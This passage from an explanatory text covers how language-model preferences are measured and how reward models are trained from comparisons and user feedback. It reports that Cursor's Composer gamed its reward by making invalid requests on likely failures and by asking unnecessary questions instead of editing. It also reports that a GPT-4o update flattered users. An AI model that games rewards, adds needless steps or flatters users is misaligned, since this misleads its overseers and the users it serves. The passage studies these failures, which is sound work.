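Chawla and colleagues propose that each choice comes from one of several rankings, drawn at random, much as the ranking of Jim's adviser depended on where she had just taught. Each component of the mixture has its own scores for all 50 items. For every comparison, the model draws component k with probability π_k. It then either tosses a coin, with probability α_k, or follows the Bradley–Terry rule for that component:

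P_k(A over B) = α_k/2 + (1 − α_k)/(1 + exp(−(r_k(A) − r_k(B))))

The coin toss allows for cases where a model says it cannot choose and picks at random. If α_k is 0.2, a score gap that would otherwise produce a 73% preference produces a 68% preference.

Birnbaum's objection to drawing a new ordering for every answer is weaker when a model answers each question in a new conversation. But each conversation then contains only one comparison, so researchers never see a complete ordering and have to infer the components from the percentages alone.

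The researchers allowed up to five components and calculated an effective number that takes account of their weights. Two equally common components count as 2, but a 90–10 split counts as only 1.4. The results were:

| Model | Moral Machine | Half-lives | Jokes | City populations |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| DeepSeek-R1 14B | 4.89 | 4.08 | 1.64* | 2.99 |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 3.86 | 1.99 | 2.00 | 2.18 |
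| Gemma 3 12B | 1.93 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 1.00 | 1.00 | 3.12 | 1.00 |
| OLMo 3 7B | 2.43 | 1.00 | 3.49* | 4.86 |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 2.81* | 4.48 | 1.88 | 3.03 |
| Qwen 3.6 35B | 2.85 | 2.97* | 1.00 | 1.11 |

An asterisk marks a fit that did not settle reliably on an answer.

The highest component counts are the least reliable. Chawla and colleagues tested their method on artificial data with one, two, three or five components. With one component, it recovered the scores almost perfectly. With five, it recovered the main component well, but the scores in the rarer components were less accurate. It also performed poorly when many components resembled each other or when most choices were 50/50. An effective count of 4.89 is close to the maximum the researchers allowed, so it is better evidence that there are several components than that there are exactly five.

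A mixture with more components always fits the choices used for fitting at least as well. Five rankings of 50 items use about 250 adjustable numbers, compared with 50 for one ranking and its coin toss. The researchers therefore held out all the choices for a fifth of the pairs at a time and predicted them from the rest. In most cases the mixture predicted at least as well as a single ranking, with the largest gains on half-lives and the Moral Machine. On jokes and city populations the gain was small or absent, even though the fit found several components for more than half of the models. The extra components there may describe little that a single ranking misses.

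### Whether the components are values

Reading the components as moral outlooks works well in one case. Gemma 4 31B has a single ranking on the Moral Machine cases, which favours saving children and pregnant women over executives and criminals. Chawla and colleagues fitted the same statistical model to people's answers and found a similar ranking behind 59% of them. A second component, covering 26%, was roughly the reverse and favoured saving doctors and executives.

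Other components are much harder to interpret. One in Gemma 3 12B favours protecting pregnant women but sacrificing a child in a stroller, which isn't a recognisable moral position. The human components have an obvious source, since the data combine answers from many people who may disagree. The researchers suggest that a model absorbs many perspectives from the people who wrote its training text and those who rate its answers, but their experiment does not test this.

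The results on city populations are the best reason for caution about treating a model's different rankings as different sets of values. Cities have a correct order by population, so a model that knew the populations would need only one ranking, yet four of the seven models have several. DeepSeek-R1 14B ranks Denver, the 19th largest US city, third in two of its components and 41st in its main one. Chawla and colleagues call this structured confusion, meaning persistent mistakes about particular items, and refer to values only in the moral and aesthetic tasks.

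But the statistics are the same in both cases, and a model could be confused about pedestrians too, for example by treating "executive" as a sign of wealth in one comparison and of usefulness in another. So a count above one can't show that a model has plural values. A count of one doesn't show a settled view either, since the researchers suspect that some models have a single ranking of half-lives because they know too little to be confused in more than one way.

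Chawla and colleagues also mention that people or models may compare items on several dimensions. A model that compared pedestrians by age when their ages were far apart, and by occupation otherwise, could produce a circle of preferences with a single rule, as Tversky's students did. The researchers pursued mixtures instead and did not test the two explanations against each other. They suggest looking for independent evidence of a mixture's components in the models' written reasoning or internal activity.

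### Changes in wording and order

Chawla and colleagues checked whether the cycles came from combining answers to different prompts. If one wording produced the ranking A, B, C and another produced B, C, A, the combined choices would look like a mixture even though each wording had a single ranking. They therefore repeated the test within each of the eight combinations of wording and order. The choices still departed significantly from a single noisy ranking in every combination they report, so differences between the prompts cannot be the whole explanation.

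This check covers the cycles but not the number of components. The mixture model has no term for wording or order, and the researchers fitted it to choices from all eight combinations together, so some of the components in the table could reflect differences in wording or order.

The four wordings were also fairly similar. For jokes, the model was asked either to "select the funnier one" or to "determine which joke is funnier", and in half the prompts it was first told that it was a comedian. The change of instruction looks like a frame. Adding the role may change the question, since a professional comedian could reasonably find different jokes funny. An observer who expected the same answers with and without the role would be assuming something about what the role means.

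Option order is a clearer case of a frame. Pouya Pezeshkpour and Estevam Hruschka reported in 2024 that it affects how models answer multiple-choice questions. Experimenters usually deal with this by showing each pair in both orders and combining the answers, as both 2026 papers do. But if a model always picks the option listed first, the combined result is 50–50, and the fitted utility function gives the two options equal utility. Treating them as equally good can be a mistake, as the example of the diner in the canteen showed. Bernheim and Rangel's P* would leave such a pair unranked, and an experimenter who analysed each order separately could see that the model was responding to position.

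### Judging what a person would pay

Some shopping and planning systems ask a language model to estimate, from a short description, how much a person would value something. In *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*, Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026) tested whether such estimates fit a single utility function in dollars.

Six models, including Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, were given a description of what a user wanted from a flight, apartment or hotel. For some questions, the models had to state the most the user would pay for an item. For others, they were given two items with their prices and had to state how much the second price would have to change to make the user indifferent between them.

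Suppose a model answers that the user would pay up to $300 for room A and $380 for room B. If A costs $200 and B costs $250, the user gains $100 from A and $130 from B. The model should therefore answer $30 when asked directly how much the price of B would have to rise to make the two rooms equally attractive. If it answers instead that B would have to become $20 cheaper, the two methods lead to different recommendations.

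Ford and colleagues asked each question 15 times and compared the averages, so random variation between answers could not easily explain a mismatch. They divided the questions into nine groups by type of item and description of the user. Five models failed the test of a single utility function in all nine groups, and Qwen 3.6 27B failed in four. Qwen's average error on hotels was the largest of all, so it may have failed in fewer groups only because its answers varied too much for the test to detect more failures.

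Even the best-fitting values typically differed from the models' average answers by 2% to 6% of the price for flights and apartments, and by 19% to 45% for hotels. The two methods gave significantly different estimates in 42% to 88% of comparisons, depending on the model, and clearly favoured opposite offers in 2% to 13%.

Comparing offers step by step caused smaller problems. If B is worth $10 more than A, and C is worth $15 more than B, then C should be worth $25 more than A when the two are compared directly. The models' direct answers differed significantly from such sums in 6% to 69% of cases, but the two rarely differed on which offer was worth more.

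The test assumes that an offer's value is the item's worth minus its price, which leaves out people with a fixed budget. Ford and colleagues also used only one wording for each kind of question, so they did not test paraphrases, and they had no human answers for comparison. People's estimates of what they would pay also depend on how they are asked. An observer could make the estimates consistent by treating "room B considered alone" and "room B compared with room A" as different options, but a booking assistant has to recommend one room and would still have no way to decide which estimate to use.

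### Preferences inferred from questions and from games

Zhou and Ackerman describe two studies from 2025 that compared the principles models state with the choices they make. Zhuojun Gu, Quan Wang and Shuchu Han tested the choices in detailed scenarios, and Ruoxi Xu and colleagues found that models often endorse one position and then act inconsistently with it. Economists trust choices over statements partly because choices have consequences for the chooser. In experiments like these, however, the "action" is usually another written answer, so a mismatch may show only that the model responds differently to general and specific questions.

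Games allow a richer comparison because several aims can conflict in the same decision. In *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models*, Abels, Fernández Domingos and Lenaerts (2026) had three models play three games that involve sharing resources with a scripted partner. In one game, contributing a token increases the two players' total earnings but costs the contributor money. The models also answered 15 sets of more direct questions, such as how to divide money or whether to spend it on retiring EU emission permits.

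They describe preferences with weights on the model's own payoff, its partner's payoff, the inequality between them and the environment. But a low contribution could mean that a model puts little weight on its partner, or that it fails to look ahead. So Abels and colleagues estimate five features of decision-making at the same time:

- how closely choices follow the calculated values
- how much the model discounts later rounds
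- how often it considers only the current round
- how strongly it tends to repeat its last action
- how often it picks at random

Together these features make up a planner in Armstrong and Mindermann's sense. Abels and colleagues can separate this planner from the preferences only because they allow no other kind of planner.

Without instructions about what to value, all three models gave roughly equal weight to their own and their partner's payoff when answering the direct questions. In the games, they gave close to zero weight to the partner's payoff and also less weight to the environment. To check whether planning mistakes explained this, the researchers looked at final rounds, which have no future to plan for. The models still earned more for themselves than their answers to the direct questions predicted. According to the researchers, preferences estimated in one game did help predict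 choices in the others.

However, the direct questions and the games may not offer the same options. Some of the questions represent the environment as an emission permit or a real cause, while the games represent it as a number of abstract units. A difference in weights between the two could therefore come from a difference in the options.

Abels and colleagues also used 24 written profiles to tell the models what to value. They could therefore compare the inferred preferences with a known target, which is almost never possible in studies of human choice. The estimates followed the targets closely overall, with correlations of 0.87 to 0.92 in the games and 0.83 for the direct questions. But for models instructed to value only the environment, the weight on the environment should have been 1. The average estimate was 0.99 in one game, 0.88 in another and 0.42 in the third, where players draw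 on a shared stock that can run out. The models may have followed the instruction less faithfully in that game, or the five features may have failed to capture how they played it, and the researchers cannot tell which from the estimate alone.

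## How chatbot reward models are trained from comparisons

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes step by step how OpenAI used people's comparisons to turn its language model GPT-3 into InstructGPT. Much of what the labellers knew never reached the reward model.

### From a prompt to a reward

OpenAI hired about 40 contractors as labellers. They wrote good answers to some prompts, and OpenAI trained GPT-3 to imitate those answers. The new model and later versions of it then produced several answers to each of about 33,000 other prompts, most of them from customers.

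Suppose the prompt is "Name two animal species that live in the ocean", an example from *reWordBench* (Wu, Yasunaga and colleagues, 2025). One answer is "Dolphin and shark." Another is "Common ocean animals include sharks, whales, and dolphins." The labeller sees the prompt and between four and nine answers, and has written instructions about what makes an answer good. She gives each answer a mark from 1 to 7 and ticks boxes to record things such as whether it gives harmful advice. She then ranks all the answers. She would probably put "Dolphin and shark" above the other answer, because the user asked for two animals.

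OpenAI split each ranking into pairs, so four answers gave six comparisons and nine gave 36. Ranking saves the labeller time, but it also guarantees that the comparisons from each list are transitive. If a labeller's choices would form a cycle when she was shown two answers at a time, as Maurice's do, the cycle would not appear in her ranking.

Training adjusts the reward model to reduce this quantity, averaged over the comparisons:

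−log σ(r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l))

Here x is the prompt, y_w is the answer the labeller preferred and y_l is the one she rejected. The function σ turns the difference between the two answers' scores into a Bradley–Terry probability, so the formula penalises the model for giving a low probability to her choice. The penalty is 0.69 if the scores are equal, 0.13 if the preferred answer scores 2 points higher, and 2.13 if it scores 2 points lower.

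In the last step, the chatbot answers new prompts and the reward model scores the answers. Training makes high-scoring answers more likely, with a penalty for moving too far from the model that imitated the labellers. OpenAI also shifted all the scores by the same amount, so that the labellers' own answers averaged zero. This shift does not determine the separate constant that could be added to each prompt's scores.

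| Information | Labeller | Reward model, when it scores an answer |
|---|---|---|
| The prompt and the answer | Yes | Yes |
| The other answers on the list | Yes | No |
| The written instructions | Yes | No |
| Anything the labeller looked up | Yes | No |
| What the customer wanted the answer for | Only what the prompt reveals | Only what the prompt reveals |

Labellers' instructions can reverse their choice between two responses. While collecting the training data, OpenAI told labellers to put helpfulness above truthfulness and harmlessness. For the final evaluation, it told them to do the opposite in most cases. A labeller following her instructions could therefore rank response A above B in the first task but B above A in the second. The reward model has no input that could distinguish the two tasks. InstructGPT also sometimes hedged over simple questions, and Ouyang and colleagues suspect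 that their instruction to reward humility about uncertain claims contributed to this.

Some labellers used a translation service to judge answers in languages they did not speak, but the reward model has to predict their verdict from the original text alone. Even the labellers had to guess the customer's purpose from the prompt. At first they also judged whether each answer was potentially harmful, but OpenAI dropped the question because it took too much speculation about how people would use the text. Toxic sentences would be harmful if one customer was running a customer-service chatbot, but useful if another was building a filter for toxic text. If both customers sent the same prompt, the reward model would treat the same sentences as one option.

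### What agreement between labellers can show

The labellers who produced the training data agreed with each other on 72.6% of comparisons. A second group, which OpenAI hired without its usual screening test, agreed on 77.3%. Agreement was lower in the earlier *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), where researchers agreed with their labellers 38% of the time when judging sentiment and 46% when judging summaries. Guessing would have given 25%. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), researchers monitored agreement throughout and agreed with labellers nearly as often as with each other.

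An agreement rate of 72.6% has several possible explanations. Perhaps every comparison is equally hard, and each labeller picks the better answer 84% of the time. Two labellers then agree with probability 0.84² + 0.16² ≈ 0.73. Perhaps 45% of the comparisons are obvious and labellers choose at random on the rest, which gives 0.45 + 0.55/2 ≈ 0.73. Or perhaps nobody makes mistakes, but 16% of labellers want the opposite of what the other 84% want.

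These explanations imply different limits on a reward model's accuracy. If the labellers choose at random on 55% of comparisons, no model can predict more than about 73% of their choices. Under the other two explanations, the limit is 84%. Ouyang and colleagues divided their labellers into five groups and trained reward models on four groups at a time. The models predicted 72.4% of the choices of labellers they had learned from and 69.6% of the choices of the group left out. Depending on which explanation is right, an accuracy of 72.4% could be close to the limit or well below it.

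Showing a labeller the same pair twice, as Birnbaum recommends for gambles, would help separate these explanations. A labeller who makes mistakes or tosses coins will sometimes change her answer, unlike one with unusual but settled preferences. But most of the comparisons for InstructGPT were each judged by only one contractor, to save money.

### What developers disclose now

People still compare answers for current chatbots. In the system card for Claude Opus 5, released in July 2026, Anthropic lists "preference selection" among the tasks it gives to crowd workers, along with safety evaluation and adversarial testing. Anthropic's *Training Data Summary* (2026) for the same model lists prompts and preference data for reinforcement learning, which is training by reward. According to the system card, the goal of training is an assistant that behaves according to the values in Anthropic's published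 constitution for Claude.

These statements don't specify how many answers a worker sees or how Anthropic turns the choices into rewards. Anthropic could use the constitution as instructions to workers, as criteria for an automatic judge or in some other way. Instructions would affect which answers workers choose, but a reward model like InstructGPT's would not receive them as input. Researchers have given more detail about the methods they proposed in 2025 and 2026, several of which put written criteria into the reward itself.

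### The same meaning in different words

Wu and colleagues tested ten reward models that were among the best on a public benchmark, RewardBench, in December 2024. Seven score one answer at a time, and the other three are language models that read both answers and choose one. Each item in the benchmark contains a prompt, a better answer and a worse one, and a model is correct if it ranks the better answer higher. The researchers altered the items in 28 ways that should not change which answer is better.

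The table gives the accuracy of three of the models before and after some of the changes. Guessing would give 50%.

| Change | Skywork Reward 8B | InternLM2 Reward 20B | Skywork Critic 70B (reads both answers) |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Ten quotation marks on each side of every text | 91 → 92 | 92 → 91 | 95 → 95 |
| Paraphrased prompt and answers | 91 → 75 | 88 → 80 | 92 → 82 |
| Letters replaced by foreign ones that look the same | 90 → 59 | 88 → 53 | 92 → 59 |
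| Format of the two maths answers swapped | 95 → 73 | 94 → 95 | 97 → 83 |
| "Bad" written beside every line of both programs | 93 → 93 | 96 → 94 | 99 → 99 |
| "Bad" beside the correct program, "good" beside the wrong one | 93 → 22 | 96 → 56 | 99 → 42 |

Swapping the formats is the most revealing test. In every maths item in RewardBench, the better answer puts its result in a box and the worse one puts it under a heading, so a reward model could do well just by favouring the box. Rubinstein and Salant's employer similarly seemed to rank candidates when he was only taking the top file from an alphabetical pile. Swapping the formats, like shuffling the pile, shows whether the choice depends on such a cue. One of the three models lost 22 points after the swap and another lost 14, while the third did not depend on the box at all.

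A language model wrote the paraphrases, and Wu and colleagues checked only a small number by hand, so some may have changed the meaning. The misleading comments in the programs are deliberately adversarial, and few labellers would see them. But a chatbot tries out a huge number of answers during training, and training can reinforce any feature that raises the score without improving the answer.

The researchers then trained a reward model to give similar scores to an answer y and its paraphrase y′. If s is the human rating of y, training reduces

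(r(x, y) − s)² + 10 × (r(x, y) − r(x, y′))²

The second term works like Broome's requirement of indifference. It penalises any difference in score between two versions of an answer that the developer has decided do not differ in any way that matters. It also helped with changes unlike paraphrases. Across all the changes, accuracy rose from 78.3% to 82.6% on altered chat items and from 65.9% to 69.1% on altered code and maths.

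However, the new model was less accurate on the original items, scoring 90.5% on chat against 93.6% for the old one. On safety items it was less accurate both before the changes (78.9% against 84.6%) and after them (73.1% against 75.3%). It still seemed to guide a chatbot better. When each reward model was used to choose the best of 64 answers, another language model judged the new one's choice better in up to 59% of cases.

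The method assumes that wording never matters in itself. That is reasonable for a question about sea animals, but a joke or a poem can lose most of its value when paraphrased. A developer who applied the penalty to every prompt would teach the reward model to ignore something many users care about.

### Length and formatting

Length is harder to classify than a swapped box. If labellers tend to choose longer answers, the reward model learns to give them higher scores and the chatbot learns to write more. A longer answer is sometimes better because it contains more, but it can also be longer without being better, like the answer that names three sea animals when the user asked for two.

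Researchers therefore check that improvements don't come only from extra words, as the 2020 work on summaries did. Wu and colleagues repeated their comparison using only pairs of answers whose lengths differed by at most three tokens, the short pieces of text that language models process. Their new reward model still won 58%, 57% and 52% of the time in three tests, though 52% is hardly more than chance.

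Public rankings of chatbots have the same problem. On the website Chatbot Arena, visitors vote between the answers of two anonymous chatbots, and a Bradley–Terry model turns the votes into a ranking. Since 2024 the site has also offered a ranking with "style control", which adds terms for differences in length and in formatting, such as headings, bold type and lists. With length alone, the formula is

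P(A over B) = σ(r(A) − r(B) + b × (difference in length))

where the votes determine b as well as the scores. Suppose A wins 60% of its votes against B, which corresponds to a gap of 0.41. If A's answers are usually long enough to add 0.30 by themselves, the corrected gap is 0.11, and the model predicts that A would win about 53% of votes if the lengths were equal.

The correction treats length as a frame. If A's answers are longer because they include a warning that B's leave out, the correction may take away credit that A deserves. The correction also requires each chatbot's answers to vary in length. If A's answers were always exactly 200 words longer than B's, and the length gap between every other pair of chatbots were also fixed, any value of b would fit the votes because the scores could change to compensate. Salant and Rubinstein's observer had a similar problem when he could not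 separate what caught someone's attention from what she liked.

### Putting the criteria into the reward

A developer can supply the criteria for judging answers directly, rather than rely on a reward model to infer the labellers' instructions from their choices. In *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025), a language model receives a question and a good reference answer, and writes a list of criteria for judging other answers. Each criterion has a weight and is categorised as essential, important, optional or a pitfall. For the question about sea animals, an essential criterion might be that the answer names exactly two species. If brevity is valuable, the list should include an optional criterion for it, so that length counts only where someone has decided it should.

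*DEEPRUBRIC* (2026) uses such lists to train systems that search for information and write reports. A language model acts as judge and marks each criterion from 0 to 4, which becomes a number between 0 and 1. The rubric score is the average of these numbers, weighted by importance. For example, a report that earns full marks on a criterion with weight 3, half marks on one with weight 2 and nothing on one with weight 1 scores (3 + 1 + 0)/6 ≈ 0.67. The full reward is

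0.5 × rubric + 0.2 × format + 0.2 × citations + 0.1 × search

These weights can determine which report gets the higher reward. Suppose each part is scored from 0 to 1. The report above would get 0.83 if it had perfect format, citations and searches. A report that met every criterion in the rubric but scored only 0.4 for both format and citations would get 0.76. Formatting therefore still affects the reward, by an amount the developer has chosen.

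Criteria can also reintroduce checks made outside the text. The grader in *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (2026) gives no, half or full credit for each criterion when it has a correct answer for comparison. For other criteria, it must extract the relevant value from the response and pass it to a scoring tool, without judging whether the value is right.

Someone still has to choose the criteria. *CDRRM* (2026) trains a language model to write them after reading the prompt, the answer that people chose and the answer they rejected. This supplies one thing that InstructGPT's reward model lacked, because the criteria can reflect what decided the choice between these two answers. But a sufficiently capable model can find a criterion to justify any choice once it has seen which answer people chose. Labelling each option with its menu fits any choice for the same reason. The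 useful test is therefore whether the criteria predict choices that the model has not seen.

By that test, the results so far are modest. *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026) reports that criteria written for each query predict people's choices between reports better than one general list. The best version predicted about 66% of unseen choices. The score gap between preferred and rejected reports was also small relative to its variation across pairs, so the scores did not clearly separate good reports from bad ones. People may often disagree about these reports, in which case 66% would be closer to the highest achievable accuracy than it looks.

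A list of criteria works only if it contains everything that matters. Mamou's relevance claim makes the same assumption about the description of a decision problem. Chatbots in training are good at exploiting what a list leaves out. *AMARIS* (2026) describes a system that inspects answers during training and revises the criteria when it finds signs of cheating, such as answers stuffed with keywords from the criteria, flattery of the user and unnecessary length. Each revision changes the reward function that the chatbot is trained to maximise.

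Most of the work is in judging. If a judge marks each criterion separately, eight reports and ten criteria require 80 judgments, while an ordinary reward model would produce only eight scores. The judge is also a language model, so it may apply even explicit written criteria inconsistently. The models in *reWordBench* that read both answers lost accuracy after paraphrasing too.

### Groups of labellers

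When labellers disagree because they want different things, a developer could give the reward model another input, g, for the labeller's group. The score r(x, y) then becomes r(x, y, g), and the same answer can score 2 for one group and −1 for another. Ouyang and colleagues suggested training chatbots that adapt to the preferences of particular groups but did not build one.

OpenAI's experiment with five groups of labellers gives only a rough idea of how much this might help. Predictive accuracy was less than three percentage points lower for the group left out of training than for the others, so these labellers' preferences had a lot in common. But they were mostly English speakers from the United States or Southeast Asia, and OpenAI had selected them partly for agreeing with its researchers' rankings. Chatbot users' preferences may differ much more from one another.

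A group label works like a limited redescription, splitting "this answer" into "this answer for a nurse" and "this answer for a patient". Because the labels recur across prompts, new choices can contradict the model. The developer has to assume that members of a group want roughly the same thing. Smaller groups make that assumption safer but leave fewer comparisons for estimating each score.

The user must also tell the chatbot which group they belong to, or the chatbot must infer it. Some answers affect people other than the user. Ouyang and colleagues say that when a text disproportionately affects a minority group, developers may want to give more weight to labellers from that group, but developers cannot work out how much more from comparisons, however many they collect.

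A simpler addition is to let a labeller say that two answers are equally good, as OpenAI did in its final evaluation of InstructGPT. *TODO* (2024) adapts chatbot training to comparisons that allow ties. Allowing ties distinguishes a labeller who sees no difference from one who has to pick at random, but not from one who would choose differently tomorrow.

### Models that compare two answers

The remaining remedy is to drop the assumption that each answer has one score. *Beyond Bradley-Terry Models* (2024) presents a general preference model, which represents each answer by several numbers and calculates the chance that one answer beats another from both sets of numbers. In the simplest version, A has two coordinates (a₁, a₂), B has (b₁, b₂), and

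P(A over B) = σ(a₁b₂ − a₂b₁)

This formula can represent Maurice's choices. If home, Rome and mountaineering lie in that order at equal distances around a circle of radius 1.07, each beats the next 73% of the time. Swapping A and B reverses the sign inside the brackets, so the order in which the two answers are listed cannot affect the result. A language model that processes the answers one after the other may give a different result when their order changes.

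*Beyond Bradley-Terry Models* reports that, in tests on cyclic preferences, the general preference model was near-perfectly accurate and Bradley–Terry scores were much less accurate. The test pairs were new but came from the same datasets as the training pairs, and the researchers had chosen those datasets because they contained cycles. The result shows that the model can represent cyclic preferences, but it is little evidence of how common they are among people who compare chatbot answers. Data like InstructGPT's would contain few cycles for the model to learn, because each labeller ranks the answers in a list, which cannot contain a cycle.

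The more coordinates each answer has, the more sets of percentages the model can fit. Nine answers form 36 pairs, and two coordinates per answer give the model only 18 numbers with which to fit the 36 percentages, so it can fail to fit them. With as many coordinates per answer as there are answers, it could fit any percentages for the pairs it had seen. A developer can still test its predictions on new answers, because the model has to compute their coordinates from their text.

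Training a chatbot without scores requires a different goal. In 2023 researchers at Google DeepMind proposed Nash learning from human feedback, which looks for a way of answering, possibly at random, that no other way beats more than half the time. If three answers form an even cycle like Maurice's, the chatbot should give each a third of the time. Always giving the same answer would lose 73% of comparisons against the answer that beats it. A user who asks the same question three times may then get three different answers, even though nobody's preferences have changed.

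The Nash method always picks an answer that beats every other. In the earlier example, where fitted scores put B above A against the majority's choice, a chatbot trained this way would choose A, whether or not C was in the data. It would also leave out the information about Pell Grants, which most users reject. The method follows the majority on each comparison, regardless of how much anyone gains or loses.

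Comparing answers directly can take a lot of computation. To find the best of 64 answers, an ordinary reward model processes each one once. A model that must read two answers together would need to process 2,016 pairs to compare them all. The general preference model avoids most of this computation because it calculates each answer's coordinates separately and then combines them.

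## Systems that infer rewards from what users do

When a developer asks a labeller to compare answers, the developer knows which answers she saw. Many products instead learn from what people do while using them, such as which road they take, which code they accept or which posts they reply to. Before treating one of these actions as a choice, the developer has to decide what else the person could have done.

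### Routes in Google Maps

In *Massively Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Google Maps*, Barnes and colleagues (2023) inferred what travellers want from a route. They used trips people had made with the app's navigation on, leaving out those with loops, poor GPS signals or unusual lengths. They trained on 110 million trips and tested on 10 million.

In their model, each state is a road segment and each action is a move to the next segment. Every move has a reward of zero or less (a cost), and a route's reward is the sum of the rewards for its moves. The model assumes that the traveller could have taken any route through the road network to the same destination. Training begins with predicted travel times and hand-set penalties for things like U-turns and unpaved roads, then adjusts the costs to make the routes people took more likely.

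A predicted route counts as accurate only if it exactly matches the route the traveller took. Accuracy rose from about 43% with the hand-set costs to about 50% for driving worldwide, and from about 45% to 56% for mopeds and scooters in nine metropolitan areas. Barnes and colleagues report these as relative gains of 15.9% and 24.1%, and say they applied the method on a large scale in Google Maps.

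Much of the improvement came from giving every link in the road network its own adjustable number. In the nine areas, a simple formula using general features such as distance and road type predicted 45.5% of driving routes, while the link-by-link numbers predicted 49.3%. But some of these numbers correct errors in the map and don't reflect drivers' preferences. In Nottingham, the map marked a road as private because of a gate that never closes. Drivers used the road anyway, so the model gave it a large positive correction. In Spokane, the map showed a road as drivable although posts blocked it, so the model gave it a large negative correction, even though drivers never had the option of using it.

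Routes that drivers don't know about cause a similar problem. Suppose a back road takes 10 minutes and the main road takes 12, and drivers keep taking the main road. The model can fit this behaviour by giving the back road a penalty worth more than two minutes. It would do so whether drivers had tried the back road and disliked it or had never heard of it. The app would then recommend the main road, and even fewer drivers would discover the back road.

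Barnes and colleagues considered a smaller set of options, the five or so routes that the Maps service returns for a journey, but rejected it because the route people took was often missing. Using the larger set makes sense if the aim is to find better routes than the service already offers, but it assumes that drivers know every road.

A driver may also follow the route a navigation app suggests without considering any others, so her trip partly reflects how the app was already scoring routes. Barnes and colleagues accept that their system will learn some rewards that do not reflect what users want, even though they removed poor-quality trips.

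They also had to make an assumption about how travellers choose routes based on rewards. Their best method assumes that travellers weigh many routes over the next ten segments and follow the best route after that. It predicted 50.3% of driving routes in the nine areas, against 50.1% for the next best method, so the result is only slight evidence about how people plan.

### Accepted and rejected code

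Cursor is a code editor with a feature called Tab, which predicts a programmer's next edit and displays it as a suggestion. She can accept it by pressing the Tab key. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain (2025), in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, explain how the company trains Tab on these responses. In their simplified version, an accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one earns −0.25 and showing nothing earns 0. If p is the chance that the programmer will accept, the average reward for showing a suggestion is

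0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25

so Tab does best by showing a suggestion only when that chance is above 25%. The real reward also takes account of the size of the suggestion and the possibility of making more suggestions elsewhere in the code.

Cursor chose these numbers, which can't be inferred from the logs. Under them, one accepted suggestion makes up for three rejected ones. A programmer who loses her train of thought at every interruption might prefer a different ratio, but Cursor can't learn that ratio from her use of the Tab key. Cursor also chose the zero for showing nothing, since she can't accept or reject a suggestion that Tab withholds.

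The new model made 21% fewer suggestions than the old one, and programmers accepted them at a 28% higher rate. If the number of requests stayed the same, programmers accepted about as many suggestions as before (0.79 × 1.28 ≈ 1.01), and the benefit was almost entirely that they had fewer to reject. For example, if they had previously accepted 30 suggestions out of 100, they would now accept about 30 out of 79, and rejections would fall from 70 to 49.

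A rejection is harder to define than an acceptance. RLinf's *A First Look at the “Last Mile” of Agent Deployment* describes a similar system that records a rejection if the programmer makes another edit or does not press Tab within ten seconds. The system therefore also records a rejection when a programmer stops to answer the phone, or finds the suggestion useful but types her own version.

Cursor's training method needs programmers' responses to the current model's suggestions. Releasing a new version and collecting responses for the next round of training takes 1.5 to 2 hours. Each version determines which suggestions programmers see, and therefore what the next version can learn from. The method relies on some randomness, so Tab may still occasionally show unpopular kinds of suggestion, but there is less evidence about them as Tab shows them less often.

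In *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (2026), Jackson, Trapani and colleagues at Cursor describe a similar approach for Composer, a model that edits code and runs commands to carry out a user's instructions. They report that the company can release an improved version as often as every five hours. In A/B tests, which randomly assign users to different versions of a product, the changes made Composer's edits stay in users' code 2.28% more often, and users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied follow-up messages. Whether code stays is a better measure than whether someone accepted it, because users may accept code and later remove it.

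Composer also learned two ways to avoid bad rewards. Cursor had been discarding examples in which Composer made an invalid request to read a file or run a command, so Composer began making invalid requests on tasks where it was likely to fail, which spared it the penalty. It also began asking questions instead of making risky edits, because it could not lose reward for code it had not written. Cursor responded by counting invalid requests as failures and changing the reward for edits.

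Jackson and colleagues argue that a model has a harder time getting away with cheating in real use than in a simulation, because real users are trying to get things done. They add that if the reward captures what users want, a higher reward means a better model by definition. But it is hard to know whether it does. Users' recorded responses did not stop Composer from asking too many questions, and Cursor found the problem by monitoring how often the model edited code.

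### Reactions to chatbot replies

In April 2025 OpenAI released an update that made GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT, flatter users, fuel their anger and urge them to act impulsively. It began withdrawing the update three days after completing the release. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that training had included a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. This was one of several changes that had each looked beneficial alone. OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery, and that user feedback probably made the problem worse because it can favour agreeable replies. The assessment, which OpenAI called early, does not measure how much the clicks contributed.

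A thumbs-up shows that someone approved of a reply at the time. Suppose a user asks whether to leave her job and clicks thumbs-up on a reply that calls the idea brave. She may not have seen a reply that set out the risks, and her click stays in the data even if she regrets leaving a month later. In *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not fully considered how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time.

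Meta has published more detail about a similar method. Han, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, trained a reward model on the heart-shaped "Love" reactions that users leave on replies from the chatbot Meta AI. Only about one reply in 1,000 receives a heart. The reward model takes a reply and up to ten preceding turns of the conversation as input and predicts the chance of a heart. Its training treats every reply without a heart as a negative example, whether the user disliked the reply, was in a hurry or never leaves reactions.

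Before using the model for training, Han and colleagues checked its predictions against the results of past A/B tests. Across ten versions of the chatbot, the average predicted score correlated at 0.95 with the actual rate of hearts. But Meta had not trained any of those versions to earn hearts, so the correlation was weaker evidence about what would happen once it did.

They then combined the heart score with separate rewards for helpfulness and safety, which they had learned from annotators' comparisons. In a new A/B test, they gave users one of three versions, each of which answered at least a million prompts:

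| | No weight on hearts | Weight of 0.1 | Weight of 0.3 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Hearts per million replies, approximately | 1,000 | 1,097 | 1,280 |
| Change in helpfulness score | – | −4% | −16% |
| Replies containing "bye" | 0.72% | 2.0% | 2.8% |

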